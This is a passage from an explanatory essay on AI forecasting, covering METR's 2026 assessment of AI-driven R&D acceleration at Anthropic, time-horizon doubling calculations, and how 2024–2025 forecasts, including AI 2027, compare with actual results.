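| 3 hours 6 minutes | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months | 9.3 years |
| 16 minutes | 12.9 | 51 months | 90 months | 12.9 years |
| 9 minutes | 13.7 | 55 months | 96 months | 13.7 years |

With a doubling every four months, starting from 16 minutes instead of about three hours adds 14 months to the wait. But if each doubling takes a year, the wait from 16 minutes grows from a little over four years to nearly 13. The assumed pace matters more than the starting point, so Naam's claim about slow growth at OpenAI challenges the forecasts more seriously than his factor of 33 does.

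The table also uses 2,000 hours as the target in every row, which is doubtful because AI Futures chose that target for tasks timed METR's way. If an expert needs only a tenth of the time, the same year-long task takes her 200 hours. Starting from 16 minutes, AI would then need 9.6 doublings, which take 38 months at four months each, almost the same as the 37 months from METR's figure. Converting the current horizon but not the target to experts' time makes AI look further behind than it is.

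The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum post, calculated when AI would manage a task of one working month. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% success delayed the date by a few months on the recent trend, but by about a year on the slower long-run trend. The post advises against extending the trends much beyond a month, and 2,000 hours is about 12 times as long. By then AI might be doing much of the research that improves AI, which would speed up progress, while limits on computing power could slow it.

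### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for direct evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for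 other kinds of uncertainty.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that it is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. That lower figure fits Naam's suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two caveats from METR. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

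METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, isn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff, data and small experiments without increasing its training compute any faster. The 80% is METR's judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without the AI tools to provide a comparison like the RADAR group that worked without learning.

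Outsiders can't check that judgement properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. McCandlish's reason isn't absurd, but the redactions mean that the most influential estimate of late 2026 rests largely on trust in METR.

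METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the confidential version that METR saw was just under 2, and Anthropic called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

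### Whether AI shortens the doubling time

If AI speeds up AI research, the improved AI may speed it up further, and each doubling could take less time than the last. Suppose reaching a given horizon takes 13 doublings and the first takes four months. At a steady pace, all 13 take 52 months. They take 30 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, and 98 months if each is 10% longer, perhaps because good ideas become harder to find. These small changes compound, so the fastest and slowest cases end more than five years apart.

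Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. If an experiment needs one day of programming and four days of running on chips, an AI that makes the programming 12 times as fast cuts the total from five days to just over four, which raises the pace by about 22%. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence and puts the company's overall acceleration at about a factor of 2.

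Even so, an AI-driven doubling of the overall pace would be remarkable. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up from AI of 1.7, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. If the true acceleration is only 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3, which would have surprised them much less. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

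The November update uses several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speed-up give mid-2028. The full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These dates agree fairly well, but most depend on Anthropic's data, so an error in its index or surveys could affect several at once.

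Zvi accepts that a superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report by treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would still be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic conflicts less than it appears to, because METR measured the pace on well-defined tasks, while Naam's figures cover whatever researchers asked AI to do. AI can also speed up research despite short horizons on real work. An assistant that is reliable only for 16-minute tasks can save a researcher hours a day if she checks its work and tells it what to do next. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI this way, although METR saw signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon contribute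 more.

Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much of the remaining research is like the well-defined tasks. If researchers still have to choose the experiments and interpret unclear results, they will limit the pace however fast the AI writes code. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

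OpenAI's data could help settle the question if the company keeps publishing them on the same basis. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach just over two hours by October 2027 if it doubled every four months, but only 32 minutes if it doubled every year.

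## Forecasts of 2024 and 2025 checked against results

Nobody can yet say whether AI Futures or Naam is right about 2027, but many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 can now be checked. Most of those about AI models' abilities were too cautious.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, the heads of AI companies and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company heads slightly overestimated it. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the panel whose experts forecast AGI for 2050. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

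| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for the leading AI companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |
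| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by the end of 2025 |

Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd thinks his revenue forecast may prove too high, which would make it his only overestimate.

### Checking the scorecard

The experts' forecast of a 14% score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which surveyed its panel in November and December 2025. The experts didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

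That is lower than Todd's 53%, but the test was small. A reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set that size, 53% would be eight problems, a difference of three. The experts predicted far slower progress than either figure shows.

The time horizon result is closer to the forecasts than Todd suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, which METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026, passed the public's forecast but fell slightly short of the other two, with more than seven months left in the forecast period. The panel also answered this question in April and May 2026, so it was forecasting eight months ahead rather than 18.

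The FrontierMath forecasts and the latest scores refer to different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a correction in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. In the most extreme case, no model could have got credit for any of those problems before the correction, so a score of 40% would have meant solving 69% of the rest. Some of the later rise in scores could therefore come from the correction. But on the old version, models had already passed Todd's forecast of 32%, a year before the date he gave.

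### Forecasters who weren't too slow

Respondents to another survey forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected far faster progress than LEAP's experts did. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (forecast 88%, result 80.9%).

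Forecasts also depended on when people made them. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, forecasts for FrontierMath rose sharply after OpenAI's o3 scored 24% in December 2024, because that result had passed the earlier median for the end of 2025. An early group of 15 people overshot on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), with a median of 65.7%.

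Even the bullish survey greatly underestimated revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even if revenue had tripled annually from an up-to-date figure, it would have reached only $19.2 billion.

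Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that low scores can grow exponentially. A score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 16% after 18 months, while one that gains two points every six months reaches only 8%.

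Extending the recent trend would also have helped predict when AI would forecast events better than superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives LEAP's median dates for this as 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. A linear extrapolation in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had AI matching superforecasters in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI has probably matched them already, although the human forecasts date from 2024 and LEAP's dates are for surpassing superforecasters rather than matching them.

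### The estimate of 2054

The largest error concerned mathematics. According to Todd, the researchers' median forecast in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's, in about 2054. The Clay Institute hasn't yet confirmed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, but if the proof stands, that forecast was about 28 years too late.

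Their estimate had also moved in the wrong direction. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported the 2023 survey's answer as 27 years, which pointed to 2050. Yet over the same year, their date for AI doing every task better than people moved earlier, to 2042. The two 2024 answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could outperform every mathematician at ordinary work and still fail at a problem none of them has solved. But the 12-year gap suggests that many respondents thought of great mathematical discoveries as a separate kind of achievement.

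LEAP's experts were less pessimistic, perhaps partly because they had an easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

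### How "AI 2027" has fared so far

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with the pace they had predicted. OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, AI companies reached $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI was worth that much after six months, in October, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

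In February 2026 they estimated that, overall, the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The median across individual predictions was higher, at 84%, but they thought it fairer to average by category. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%, and Todd, using a later update, gives 70 to 90%.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest relative to the forecast. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, with OpenAI earning about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the gap had grown, as the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest company and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

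The score for time horizons depends on the version of the prediction. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. The lower figure is fairer for judging what readers were told.

A slower pace delays the scenario's main event, in which AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. The start, January 2027, is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted for the slower growth they expected in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

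But the scenario's predictions for 2025 were mostly about better benchmark scores, more revenue and more capable agents, which many people expected. Their accuracy provides little support for the scenario's distinctive claim that AI will then speed up its own development enormously.

### What company leaders said about 2025

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher on company leaders than Todd is. By 4 September 2026, the website had settled five prominent predictions, including three by company leaders that were all wrong. It counted only one as correct, a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

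Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made the boldest forecasts. In May 2024 he answered "Next year" when asked how long it would take to reach AGI, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). Later that year he predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

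Sam Altman predicted that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies". He was half right, because some companies started using agents, but few saw much change in their output. His prediction is also hard to call wrong because he wrote "may".

The third forecast is Dario Amodei's, which the AI Forecast Ledger summarises as "AI writes 90% of code" by 2025. Two months after that deadline, he told Patel about engineers who no longer wrote code, but they were only some of the staff at one AI company.

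Todd and the AI Forecast Ledger differ partly because the ledger counts a forecast as a miss if the event happens late, while Todd considers how late it was. He suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. This rule works fairly well for forecasts about code but is very generous for longer forecasts. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Tripling the time allowed would move his deadline into the early 2030s, around Patel's date for AI that learns any office job.

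Some statements can't be proven wrong because they include no date or test. In February 2025, for example, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view". Fortune (2025), which quoted him, noted that such predictions help justify the enormous sums going into AI and that many researchers regard them as marketing.

Forecasts of the wider economy have a better record because most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Altman has since admitted that he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, according to Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people in the industry were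 right about how fast AI would improve, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

### Who chooses the questions

Todd scored his forecasts in October 2026, but four of the five rows in his table concern the end of that year. Scoring early favours the conclusion that forecasters underestimated progress. A forecast is clearly too low once models pass it, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the deadline. Someone checking December forecasts in October may therefore find several clear underestimates and no clear overestimates, even if the forecasts are evenly split between the two. For this reason, Todd's $225 billion forecast could not yet be scored.

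The conclusions also depend on what forecasters choose to ask about. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all use tasks with answers that are easy to check, the kind on which AI has improved fastest. One advance in training can raise all three scores, so the three underestimates aren't independent pieces of evidence. A forecaster who had asked about GDP, employment and hospital waiting lists might have concluded that hardly anything had changed.

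The AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias, because it collects the "loudest" predictions, and predictions of modest progress seldom make headlines. Its rules can also change what a prediction means. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

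### Why accurate benchmark forecasts don't settle the date of AGI

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to score 90% on a programming test in 2027. One predicts AGI in 2031 because she thinks such tests cover most of what matters, while the other predicts it in 2060 because he thinks most jobs depend on things the tests leave out. If AI scores 90%, both will have been right about the test, and the result will give no reason to prefer one AGI date over the other.

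Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of AI Futures and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, whose forecasts of when AGI would arrive differed by decades, largely because they disagreed about how much can be learned from benchmarks. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

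The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found that participants in the institute's 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress, after 38 of the 172 questions had been settled. Superforecasters had given the AI results on four benchmarks an average chance of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Participants had also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Accuracy across all the settled questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks such as human extinction.

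A failed forecast counts against an AGI date that depends on the same belief. Anyone who gave a late date because they thought AI was decades away from original mathematics now needs another reason. LEAP's experts may soon face a similar problem. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, but Claude Mythos has already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes only 1.4 doublings, or about ten months even at METR's old pace of one doubling every seven months. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, the experts will have been three years too slow again. That would be a reason to expect AGI sooner than they do, but we couldn't tell how much sooner, because their definition also requires AI to outperform professionals in every office occupation.

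The 2022 tournament also included a question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will depend partly on which definition of AGI Bostrom uses.
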